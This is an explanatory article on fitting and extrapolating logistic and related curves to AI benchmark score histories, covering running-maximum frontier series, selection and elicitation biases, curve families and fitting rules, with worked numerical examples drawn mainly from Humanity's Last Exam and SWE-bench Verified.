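# Fitting and extrapolating logistic curves to AI benchmark scores

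## Benchmark score histories and the curves fitted to them

Humanity's Last Exam is an AI benchmark, a fixed set of 2,500 exam questions with known answers. The best reported score on it rose from 8% in January 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026. A score history lists the scores on one benchmark, each with the date of the model that achieved it. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve or a straight line to a score history and extend it to predict later scores. The usual S-shaped choice is the logistic curve, which starts flat, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling. The arithmetic can be done by hand, but the reliability of the prediction depends on both the scores and the curve.

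*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, provides the low end of the score history. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions. The organisers tried each question on several leading language models and passed it to human reviewers only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for review. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, 8.0%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% but only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter partly caused the low scores, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress because models sometimes guess right.

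Scores then climbed quickly. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard run by one of the benchmark's two makers, had a top score of 18.57% on April 1, 2025. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a February 2026 paper about a different reasoning test, cites about 38% as the best result on the public leaderboard. A web digest of Anthropic's system card, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a figure of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The 74.2% belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score is on the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. New models do not always beat old ones, so forecasters usually keep only the running maximum, the best score so far at each date.

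The 8% and the 74.2% were measured under different conditions. In 2025 the models worked from a standard prompt that asked for reasoning and then an answer, and o3-mini judged whether the answer was correct. Fable 5.2 had tools and ran at its highest effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the setup for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which had web search, page fetching, code execution and a budget of up to a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there. The exam itself also changed early on, and Scale Labs describes a public set that shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after community feedback and the removal of searchable questions.

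Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting the best score from a given model. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and about 8 points higher with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, most of the 66-point rise had other causes, with longer reasoning at test time accounting for an unknown part of it. A curve fitted to the raw scores cannot separate these causes, so it extrapolates their combined effect.

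### What the forecasts are for

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that benchmarks guide decisions about deploying models and inform policy and regulation. Forecasting benchmark scores gives decision-makers some time to prepare. A developer who expects a worrying score on a test of dangerous skills next year can start on safeguards now, and a regulator can consider whether a rule will still make sense when it takes effect.

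Developers already reason from trends, though not always from logistic curves. In its risk assessment of Fable 5.1's sister model, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, partly because the model's effect on the pace of the company's own research was in line with current trends. The research organisation Epoch AI extrapolates a trend in general capability and checks for departures from it. In simulated data, its method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two to three months.

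People who build benchmarks want to know how long a new test will stay useful. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart and were close to the highest level observed. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Phan and colleagues, who did not fit a curve, thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on their exam by the end of 2025. The leaderboard figure in the February 2026 paper was still about 38%.

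### Why a bounded score suggests an S-shape

The score on most benchmarks is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so it must lie between 0% and 100%. A straight line fitted to rising scores will exceed 100% if extrapolated far enough.

The bounds on a benchmark score imply only that its rise has to stop. Explaining the S-shape also requires an account of how scores change as models become more capable. Epoch AI assigns each model a single number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability is far below the difficulty scores no better than guessing. When capability and difficulty are about equal, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability. When capability is far above the difficulty, the score is at or near 100%, and further improvement in the model barely changes it.

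Guessing can put a benchmark's floor above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it is about 5% at most, because only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and each of those has at least five options.

If a model could solve every question up to a certain difficulty and none above it, and most questions were of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard, then a steadily improving model would solve a few, then many, then the last few. Its score would trace an S. Real tasks somewhat fit this all-or-nothing pattern. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found that a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A benchmark made of one easy batch and one very hard batch would instead produce two climbs with a plateau between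 them.

Plotting the curve against time further assumes that capability grows at a fairly steady rate, because Epoch AI's S-curve relates score to capability. Epoch AI estimates that record-setting models gain an average of about 0.6 units a year on its capability scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If that rate doubled, the later part of the curve would be steeper than the earlier part would lead a forecaster to expect. Even with steady growth, the logistic is one of several S-shaped families that a forecaster might choose.

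### The logistic curve and the logit

The logistic curve gives the score y at time t as

y = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

where exp is the exponential function and L, k and t0 are constants that the forecaster either estimates from the data or fixes in advance.

L is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches but never passes. If every question has a correct answer key and some future model could answer it, L is 1, or 100%. Raising L stretches the whole curve upwards.

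The midpoint t0 is the date when the score reaches L/2 and is rising fastest. Changing t0 shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape.

The slope k sets how quickly the score rises. If t is in years, the score climbs at a rate of kL/4 per year at the midpoint and takes 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. That is about four and a half years when k = 1 and a little over two when k = 2. Well before the midpoint, the score grows nearly exponentially, by a factor of about exp(k) each year, and well after it, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, which is a strong assumption for a benchmark whose last questions may be hard for quite different reasons from its first.

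Curves are awkward to extend by eye, and a transformation called the logit turns this one into a straight line. For a proportion p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 - p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, which is the share of questions answered correctly divided by the share missed. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. The logit is negative for scores below 50% and positive for scores above it.

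When the ceiling L is 1, the share correct is 1 / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0))), and the share missed is exp(-k(t - t0)) divided by the same denominator. Dividing the share correct by the share missed gives exp(k(t - t0)). The logarithm of this ratio is the logit of the score, and it equals k(t - t0), so it plots as a straight line that rises by k every year and crosses zero at t0. For any other ceiling, the same steps work with p = y/L, but the forecaster must know L, because dividing by the wrong ceiling bends the line.

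On the logit scale, a one-percentage-point measurement error matters far more near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the range. Going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04 logits, while going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit.

### A forecast worked by hand

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 60% in a year, and the maximum possible score is 100%. When will the best score reach 90%?

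A score that rises from 40% to 60% in a year goes from a logit of ln(0.4/0.6), or -0.405, to a logit of ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.405. The gain of 0.81 logits per year is the estimate of k, and the midpoint falls halfway between the two dates. The logit of 90% is ln(9), or 2.197, which is 1.79 above the logit of 60%. At 0.81 logits per year, the score would take about 2.2 years to rise from 60% to 90%.

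| Years after the 60% score | Logit | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.41 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 2 | 2.03 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 2.21 | 2.20 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 17.1 | 94% |

Each year multiplies the odds by 2.25, but the yearly gain in points falls from 20 to 17 to 11 to 6. A straight line through the original percentages would reach 90% after a year and a half and 100% after two years. The logistic curve takes more than five years to reach 99%.

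### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

The curve in this example passes through both known scores exactly, but that is no evidence in its favour. With the ceiling fixed, a logistic curve has two adjustable constants, so it can pass through any two scores strictly between zero and the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 70% also passes through 40% and 60%, but it predicts about 67% a year later instead of 77%, and never reaches 90%. Both curves fit the past scores exactly, so those scores don't show which forecast is better.

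With more data points than constants, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but a close fit still partly reflects the fitting itself, because the constants were chosen to bring the curve close to the past scores. Adding a constant can improve the best possible fit to those scores and cannot worsen it, but it may make the forecast worse by bending the curve towards noise.

A backtest is a more demanding check. The forecaster fits the curve only to the scores available at an earlier date, then compares its predictions with the later scores, which are already known. The forecaster must also choose the type of curve and its ceiling using only information available at that date. Choosing a ceiling of 95% because the benchmark later leveled off there would mean using the outcome to make the forecast.

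The usual summary of the errors is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose three forecasts miss by 2, 4 and 12 percentage points. The squares are 4, 16 and 144, their average is 54.7, and the RMSE is 7.4 points, or 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is higher than the plain average of 6 points because squaring gives the 12-point miss extra weight. RMSE therefore suits a forecaster who minds one large error more than several small ones.

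Even a perfect curve would leave some error, because a benchmark is a finite sample of questions. A standard approximation of this uncertainty, for a score s on n questions, is the square root of s(1 - s)/n. For a score of 74.2% on 2,500 questions, it is about 0.9 percentage points. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately use a much smaller effective number of questions in their saturation measure, which makes the uncertainty larger.

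Humanity's Last Exam allows a rough backtest. The top score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 38% in February 2026. With the ceiling set at 100%, the logit rose from -2.44 to -0.49 in those 13 months, or 0.15 a month. Nine more months at that rate give a logit of 0.86 in November 2026, or a score of 70%. The reported score was 74.2%, so the forecast was about 4 points too low.

The small miss should not count for much. The scores in this test come from different setups, and tools added 8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, twice the size of the miss. The dates are also uncertain. A paper cited the 38% score in February 2026, so the model must have come out earlier. If it came out three months earlier, the same calculation gives 86% for November 2026, which is off by 12 points in the other direction.

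## How a frontier series is built, and why it can only rise

The backtest on Humanity's Last Exam used only a few record scores. With a longer score history, forecasters usually fit the curve to the whole frontier series, or running maximum, which gives the highest score achieved up to each date. Some of what the curve then shows comes from taking the maximum rather than from progress in AI.

### From raw scores to a running maximum

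The forecaster collects the published scores, picks one for each model, dates each model by its release, sorts the list by date and, at each date, keeps the highest score so far. The table shows these steps for seven models on an invented benchmark.

| Release date | Model | Score | Best so far | New record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | A | 30% | 30% | yes |
| March 1 | B | 38% | 38% | yes |
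| April 1 | C | 35% | 38% | no |
| June 1 | D | 38% | 38% | no (tie) |
| July 1 | E | 47% | 47% | yes |
| September 1 | F | 44% | 47% | no |
| November 1 | G | 52% | 52% | yes |

The forecaster still has to decide which values to fit. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, describes four options. The most common is to keep only strict new records, here A, B, E and G. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used this rule by default in earlier analyses.

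The named-releases option keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. A model doesn't have to beat earlier ones to be included, so this is the only one of the four options whose series can fall. If A, C, E and F were the main models in the table, the series would run 30, 35, 47, 44.

The other two options give every day a value. Daily carry-forward repeats the best available score until a new record replaces it, so May 1 gets 38%. Daily interpolation draws a straight line from each record to the next. May 1 lies halfway between the March and July records, so it gets 42.5%, a score that no model had reached by then. In a backtest, the forecaster therefore has to discard scores from after the cutoff date before interpolating, or the July result will affect the spring values.

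These choices change how much weight each record gets in the fit. Under the strict rule, three records set in one month get three times the weight of a single record that goes unbeaten for a year. Epoch AI interpolates to stop frequent releases from looking like fast progress. But the daily versions turn the four records in the table into 305 values, and standard error formulas that treat those values as separate measurements will give far too narrow a range.

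Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four options, so they do not depend on how the records are weighted. But three of the four options start from the same records, so only the named-releases series offers much of a check on whether those records are misleading.

### A frontier over date or over compute

The horizontal axis can also be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast the scores of language-model agents, use the same definition for both axes. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher or, when the axis is compute, if no model trained with less compute did. This definition includes ties, so it would keep model D, which the strict rule drops.

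The frontiers over date and over compute can contain different models. Suppose model E set a record, and model G later beat it with half the training compute. Both are on the frontier over date, because each set a record when it came out. But E is not on the frontier over compute, because G scored higher with less. The frontier over compute can therefore lose old points when a more efficient model appears.

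When a frontier is plotted by release date, a new model never removes an earlier record, but a new test of an old model can remove a later one. If someone reruns model B with better tools and it scores 48%, that score is plotted at B's release date in March, so E's 47% in July is no longer a record.

### A rise without progress

Suppose AI has stopped improving on some benchmark, and every new model's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 3. The best score so far still goes up as more models are released.

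| Models released | Expected best score | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 43.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 45.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 46.7 | 4.5 |

The last column follows from symmetry. The tenth model is as likely as any of the first nine to be the best of the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of setting a record. Adding these chances for all 50 models, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on through 1/50, gives an expected 4.5 records. A forecaster who kept only strict records would typically have four or five scores, rising by almost 7 points in total.

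The shape of the series is also misleading. The first four additional models raise the expected best score by 3.5 points, while the last thirty raise it by only 1.1. If models come out at a steady pace, the best scores rise quickly and then flatten, much as they would if they were nearing a ceiling in the high 40s.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the random variation in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests check the model's fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its attempts, and ran every configuration ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations were roughly 1 to 2 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output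 repeatable, did not remove the variation.

A standard deviation of 3 is therefore high for luck alone, though differences in test setup could account for the rest. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected best score among 50 models is 43.4, and the inflation is half as large. Developers who average several runs reduce the inflation further.

The example also assumes that the models are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, taking a test of 3,000 cases. The best observed accuracy averaged 91.7%. When the classifiers differed in ability and tended to make the same mistakes, with the best still having a true accuracy of 90%, the average fell to 91.0%. Language models also differ in ability and share much of their training data, so the no-progress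 example is close to a worst case.

Real progress also limits the inflation, because older models become less likely to set the record. If each new model is truly 1 point better than the last and the standard deviation is still 3, the running maximum settles about 2 points above the newest model's true level. That shifts the curve upward but leaves its slope roughly right. The slope is least accurate when progress slows or stops, which is also when a forecaster most wants to know whether the benchmark has levelled off. Many similar models then have a chance of setting the record, so the maximum keeps creeping up.

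### Lucky scores, and what a close fit is worth

A lucky score remains the record until another model beats it. Suppose four models have true levels of 40, 42, 44 and 46, and the second happens to score 47. The strict-record series then contains only 40 and 47, unless a later model is also lucky. Progress appears to jump and then stall, although it was steady.

In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation with 1,000 equal classifiers, a new classifier good enough to count as significantly better than 90% had only a 10% chance of reaching the expected best score of the others. So a frontier series can omit real improvements as well as include false ones.

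Many records are also set by small margins. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on each of ten public benchmarks. Oh checked whether the model with the better average had a more than negligible lead, won on most of the component tasks, and would keep its lead if a few tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On the knowledge test MMLU, where Oh varied the number of models, failures were most common among the top ten. The strict rule includes none of these checks, so a model that beats the record by half a point counts as much in the fit as one that beats it by ten points.

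Carrying scores forward also makes their errors correlated. If a record is 3 points too high, every daily value is 3 points too high until the next record. Standard errors from ordinary least squares are valid only if the errors are independent, so a fit to a running maximum will look more certain than it is.

Epidemiologists met a similar problem during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, for instance, projected the epidemic in Liberia by fitting logistic curves to cumulative case counts, which also cannot fall. To test fitting cumulative counts, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels, with a known transmission rate. They then fitted the same type of epidemic model to the weekly counts and to the running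 totals.

Both fits estimated the transmission rate about correctly on average. But the running totals were so smooth that the fit to them badly underestimated the noise, and its 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues advise fitting raw counts whenever possible and never accumulated ones.

The comparison with AI benchmarks holds for the false precision but not for the bias, and the 25% figure applies only to their simulation. Errors in a running total go in both directions and partly cancel. A running maximum includes scores that were high by luck and leaves out those that were low by luck, so its errors lean upward. An error also stays in a running total permanently, but it stays in a running maximum only until the next record.

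A forecaster can recover weekly counts from cumulative totals by subtracting each week's total from the next, but can't recover the scores that a running maximum has discarded, and so has to go back to the individual models. One option is to simulate scores scattered around a candidate curve, take their running maximum by the same rule, and check whether the result resembles the real series.

A high R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that a fitted line accounts for, is weak evidence of progress here, because any series that only rises will correlate with time. A straight line through the four expected scores in the no-progress table has an R-squared of 0.70 when the scores are plotted against the number of models, and 0.98 when they are plotted against the logarithm of that number. A single run of 50 models would be more jagged than these averages, but a line would still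 tend to fit it fairly well, even with no progress.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines to frontier models' general capability against either date or compute, using two measures of capability, and every R-squared was above 0.91. Capability rose far too much in those years for the trend to be luck. But the R-squared values are higher than they would be if all models were included, because a frontier series excludes the models that would have scattered below the line.

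The series are also short. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the running maximum on five well-known benchmarks, with 7 to 10 points for each. None of the 435 older benchmarks in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) had more than 13 improvements. With so few points, one lucky record can change the shape of the whole fitted curve.

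### Different test conditions in one series

Elicitation can change a score much more than luck does. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that provided a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and the model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model, which took far more effort to set up, reached 62.2%.

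That gap is 1.2 logits, or about a year and a half of progress at the earlier hand-worked forecast's rate of 0.81 logits a year, even though the model is the same. If a series starts with simple scaffolds and ends with elaborate ones, the fitted slope includes the gain from switching scaffolds.

A running maximum also biases a series towards scores obtained under favourable conditions. When a model has several published scores, the series includes only the highest, so it reflects the best setup as well as the best model. Models that people tune heavily get more chances at a record.

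Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this by making two forecasts. For the low-elicitation forecast, they used only scores from their own simple scaffold. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added public leaderboard results, though they acknowledge that the scaffold then differs for almost every point. The high-elicitation forecast reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, and the low-elicitation forecast reached it nearly two years later, in January 2028.

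Newer models' scores still depend on the test setup. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Scores on plain question-and-answer tests vary less. In the same research, one model scored from 74% to 80% on the science test GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

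The cleanest solution is to run every model the same way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results use one simple loop as the scaffold unless otherwise noted. A uniform series like this better isolates changes in the models, but extrapolating it only predicts what future models will score with that loop, which may be well below what a determined user could get from them. A forecaster worried about dangerous capabilities probably cares more about what that user could get, and has to accept the messier series in which setups vary.

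### Missing and selected scores

A missing score affects a running maximum only if it would have been a record. This is an advantage over an average, which can shift when developers leave out mediocre results. But a missing record leaves a flat stretch that looks the same as a lack of progress.

Benchmark scores are often missing. Krakauer assembled the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the table. For SWE-bench Verified, scores were available for 21% of the models, or about eight. Developers also abandon benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests reject correct solutions and that all the frontier models the company tested could reproduce original human-written fixes. Once a leading developer stops reporting scores, the series may level off even if that developer's models keep improving. Scores already in the series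 may also be too high if the models had seen the answers.

The most recent part of a series is the least complete. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), developers report most frontier scores, and independent checks follow weeks to months later. The paper leaves unverified scores out of its core analysis, which makes the data more trustworthy but can also exclude the newest records and create a false plateau at the end of the series, where an extrapolation is most sensitive. Ending the series a few months early avoids this plateau but lengthens the forecast.

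Selection can also happen before anyone outside the company sees a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. The copies received 1052 and 1069 points, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the leaderboard's stated margins of error, but a developer free to choose would have published the 1069. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates Arena ratings and percentages of correct answers in the same way. Forecasters don't know how many attempts were made, so what looks like one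 draw in the no-progress example may be the best of 27.

Evidence that selective reporting distorts benchmark scores more widely is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares how capable models appear on benchmarks that leading developers had publicised at least once with how capable they appear on other benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. This makes a large, general distortion less likely, but it is little evidence about any particular record, and one distorted record can change the shape of a short series.

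### Fitting a high quantile instead

A forecaster with enough data can fit a high quantile of all the scores, such as the 98th percentile, instead of the maximum. The 98th percentile is the score that 98% of models at a given date or compute level fall below. In the no-progress example, its true value is 46.2 whether 50 models come out or 5,000. More models make the estimate more precise but don't push it steadily upward.

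To fit such a curve, the forecaster changes the penalty for errors. Least squares penalizes a score above the curve as much as a score equally far below it. Quantile regression at the 98th percentile multiplies the distance from the curve by 0.98 for scores above it and by 0.02 for scores below it. Because errors above the curve are weighted 49 times as heavily, the curve moves up until only about 2% of the models are above it. A single freak result then has little effect on the curve's position.

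Estimating the 98th percentile requires a much larger sample. On average, only one model in 50 lies above it, so a forecaster with ten models in a given period has almost no data to estimate it from. The usual large-sample formula, applied to the no-progress example, gives a standard error of about 0.6 points with 200 models and 0.3 with 1,000. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted the 98th percentile against compute using about 7,000 models, most of them variants of openly available ones. They cut the evaluation budget to around 20% of the full amount by choosing carefully which models to test, but a benchmark with eight published scores has too few even for that.

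A lower quantile, such as the 90th percentile, needs less data because one model in ten scores above it. But it describes good models rather than the best ones, so a forecaster interested in the frontier would have to add an estimate of the gap between the two.

Unlike the maximum, a quantile also shifts when weak results are added to the pool or left out of it. The 98th percentile falls if hobbyists upload 500 weak variants of an old model, even though the frontier hasn't changed, and it rises if developers withhold their poor results.

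## Choosing and fitting a curve: logistic, Gompertz and log-linear forms

After preparing the scores, the forecaster picks a family of curves and a rule for measuring how far a curve lies from the scores. Curves from different families can nearly match on past scores but give very different forecasts. The rule determines which scores the fitted curve follows most closely.

### Straight lines in date and in compute

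The simplest form is a straight line in date,

y = a + bt

where a is the score at time zero and b is the gain per year. It has two constants and implies the same gain every year without end. Krakauer fitted such lines to all the models' scores, not only the records. The gains ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. At 34 points a year, a line goes from 0% to 100% in about three years.

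A log-linear fit replaces the date with the logarithm of training compute C:

y = a + b log10(C)

Like the straight line in date, the log-linear form has two constants and eventually passes 100%. Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the score rises by about 6 points a year. The log-linear fit is then also a straight line in date for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

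### Logistic curves with two, three or four constants

The two-constant logistic fixes the ceiling at 100% and leaves only the slope k and the midpoint t0 to estimate. It implies that the best models will eventually answer nearly every question correctly.

The three-constant version also estimates the ceiling L, so it can fit a benchmark that levels off at 70% or 90%. Early scores provide little evidence of where that ceiling is.

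A fourth constant can give the curve a floor, c:

y = c + (L - c) / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

A logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% rises fastest at 62.5% instead of 50%. On a multiple-choice test, a forecaster can set the floor, c, from the number of options instead of estimating it.

The fourth constant can instead make the curve asymmetric, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) note in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a critique of forecasting with S-curves. One such form is the Richards curve,

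y = L / (1 + v exp(-k(t - t0)))^(1/v)

When v is 1, this is the ordinary logistic. As v shrinks towards zero, it approaches the Gompertz curve.

### The Gompertz curve

The Gompertz curve has three constants, or two if the forecaster fixes the ceiling:

y = L exp(-exp(-k(t - t0)))

A Gompertz curve rises fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then slows gradually. With a ceiling of 100% and a rate constant of k per year, it takes 1.2/k years to go from 10% to 50% and 1.9/k years to go from 50% to 90%, whereas a logistic takes equally long over both. This shape suits a benchmark whose last questions are unusually hard. When fitted to the same scores, a Gompertz curve also tends to have a higher ceiling than a logistic.

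The earlier forecast, worked by hand, started from a score that rose from 40% to 60% in a year. The table shows extrapolations of four curves that pass through both scores.

| Curve | Two years before the 60% score | One year after | Two years after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 120.0% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 88.4% | 94.5% |
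| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 19.3% | 75.2% | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Logistic, ceiling 70% | 16.0% | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.9% |

Halfway between the dates of the two known scores, all four curves lie between 50.0% and 51.7%. Three years after the second score, they range from 70% to 120%.

### Where a line and a logistic part

The middle of a logistic curve is almost straight. If the ceiling is 100%, a straight line through the points where the curve crosses 20% and 80% stays within 1.7 percentage points of the curve between them. That gap is similar to the run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, so a handful of scores in this range isn't enough to tell a logistic from a straight line.

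The line and the logistic separate quickly above 80%, and the logistic is at 91% when the line reaches 100%. They also separate at the bottom of the range, where the logistic is still at 9% when the line reaches zero. The choice between them hardly affects a forecast from 40% to 60%, but it greatly affects the predicted date when a benchmark will reach 95%. Scores from the middle of the range don't help to choose between them.

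### Broken power laws

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws with smooth bends. In their formula, x is compute, data or model size, and y is usually an error rate, so it falls as models improve. With one bend, or break, the formula is

y = a + b x^(-c0) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c1 f)

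Here a is the error that remains however large x gets, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 is the steepness of the first segment. The break comes at x = d, c1 is the change in steepness there, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further break multiplies the second term by another factor with its own d, c and f, so a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants.

The broken power law reduces to a logistic when the first segment is flat (c0 = 0) and f equals 1/c1. The formula is then a + b / (1 + (x/d)^c1), a four-constant logistic in the logarithm of x. With other values of c0 and f, the curve can also improve before the break and bend more or less sharply there.

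Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law's forecasts with those of four simpler forms, using results from controlled training runs in which the training dataset grew. The broken power law had the lowest error on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best form had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. One of the simpler forms, a generalised version of the logistic in log x, did not have the lowest error on any of the language tasks.

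In these runs, unlike in a frontier series, the experimenters could add as many points as their budget allowed. GPT-3 results were available at eight model sizes. Fitting the curve to seven of them predicted the eighth well on some tasks, but Caballero and colleagues report that many other tasks needed considerably more points. A curve with a single break already has six constants. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict what a robot will see, still used the one-break form as a baseline, but fitted it to 47 checkpoints. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs that vary at once, such as model size and training steps, which requires even more data.

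More points don't help if they all come before the bend. When small models learned to add four-digit numbers, their error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. In the 2022 paper, extrapolation was accurate only when the fit included results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed results from at least 415. A forecaster who fits a broken power law to a benchmark therefore describes the breaks so far and assumes that no sharp one is coming.

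### What each fitting rule weights most heavily

Ordinary least squares finds the constants that minimise the sum of squared differences between the scores and the curve, so a miss of one percentage point counts the same at 50% as at 98%.

Fitting the logit of the score by least squares is easier to compute because the curve becomes a straight line. But a small error at a score of p is 1/(p(1 - p)) times as large in logits, and the fit then squares that larger error.

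Binomial likelihood treats each score as a count of correct answers. If a model gets m of n questions right and the curve gives a probability of p, that score contributes

m ln(p) + (n - m) ln(1 - p)

and the forecaster picks the constants that make the total as large as possible. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same expression for language models' correct answers to benchmark questions. Close to the best fit, the method behaves like least squares with each squared miss multiplied by n/(p(1 - p)), the inverse of the sampling variance.

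The table shows how heavily each rule penalises a small miss, relative to the same miss at 50%. The weights for 20%, 10%, 2% and 1% are the same as those for 80%, 90%, 98% and 99%, respectively.

| Score | Least squares on the score | Binomial likelihood | Least squares on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 98% | 1 | 13 | 163 |
| 99% | 1 | 25 | 638 |

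An example shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose the best scores on a 100-question benchmark in four successive years are 1%, 20%, 35% and 50%. A forecaster fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to predict the fifth year's score, then repeats the fit with a first score of 3%, which is two more correct answers.

| Fitting rule | Fifth year, if the first score is 1% | Fifth year, if the first score is 3% |
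|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the score | 72% | 71% |
| Binomial likelihood | 76% | 74% |
| Least squares on the logit | 88% | 81% |

Two lucky guesses four years before the forecast date change the logit forecast by 7 points. The logit fit also puts the latest score at 63% when it was 50%, because fitting the 1% score more closely shifts the whole curve. A forecaster who looked only at the straight line on the logit plot might not notice this error.

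A score of zero makes this worse. Forecasters often add half a question to both the correct and the incorrect counts so that the logit is finite. Zero out of 100 becomes a logit of -5.3, and zero out of 2,500 becomes -8.5, so the most influential point in the fit depends on an arbitrary correction. Fitting with a binomial likelihood doesn't require the correction, because it can use zeros as they are.

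*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) fits curves to measured success rates. It acknowledges that using likelihood would be more rigorous, but avoids it because the likelihood's curvature grows without limit near 0 and 1. Instead, it divides the gap between the curve and each score by the width of the score's confidence interval on the side where the curve falls, which keeps much of the weighting that likelihood would give.

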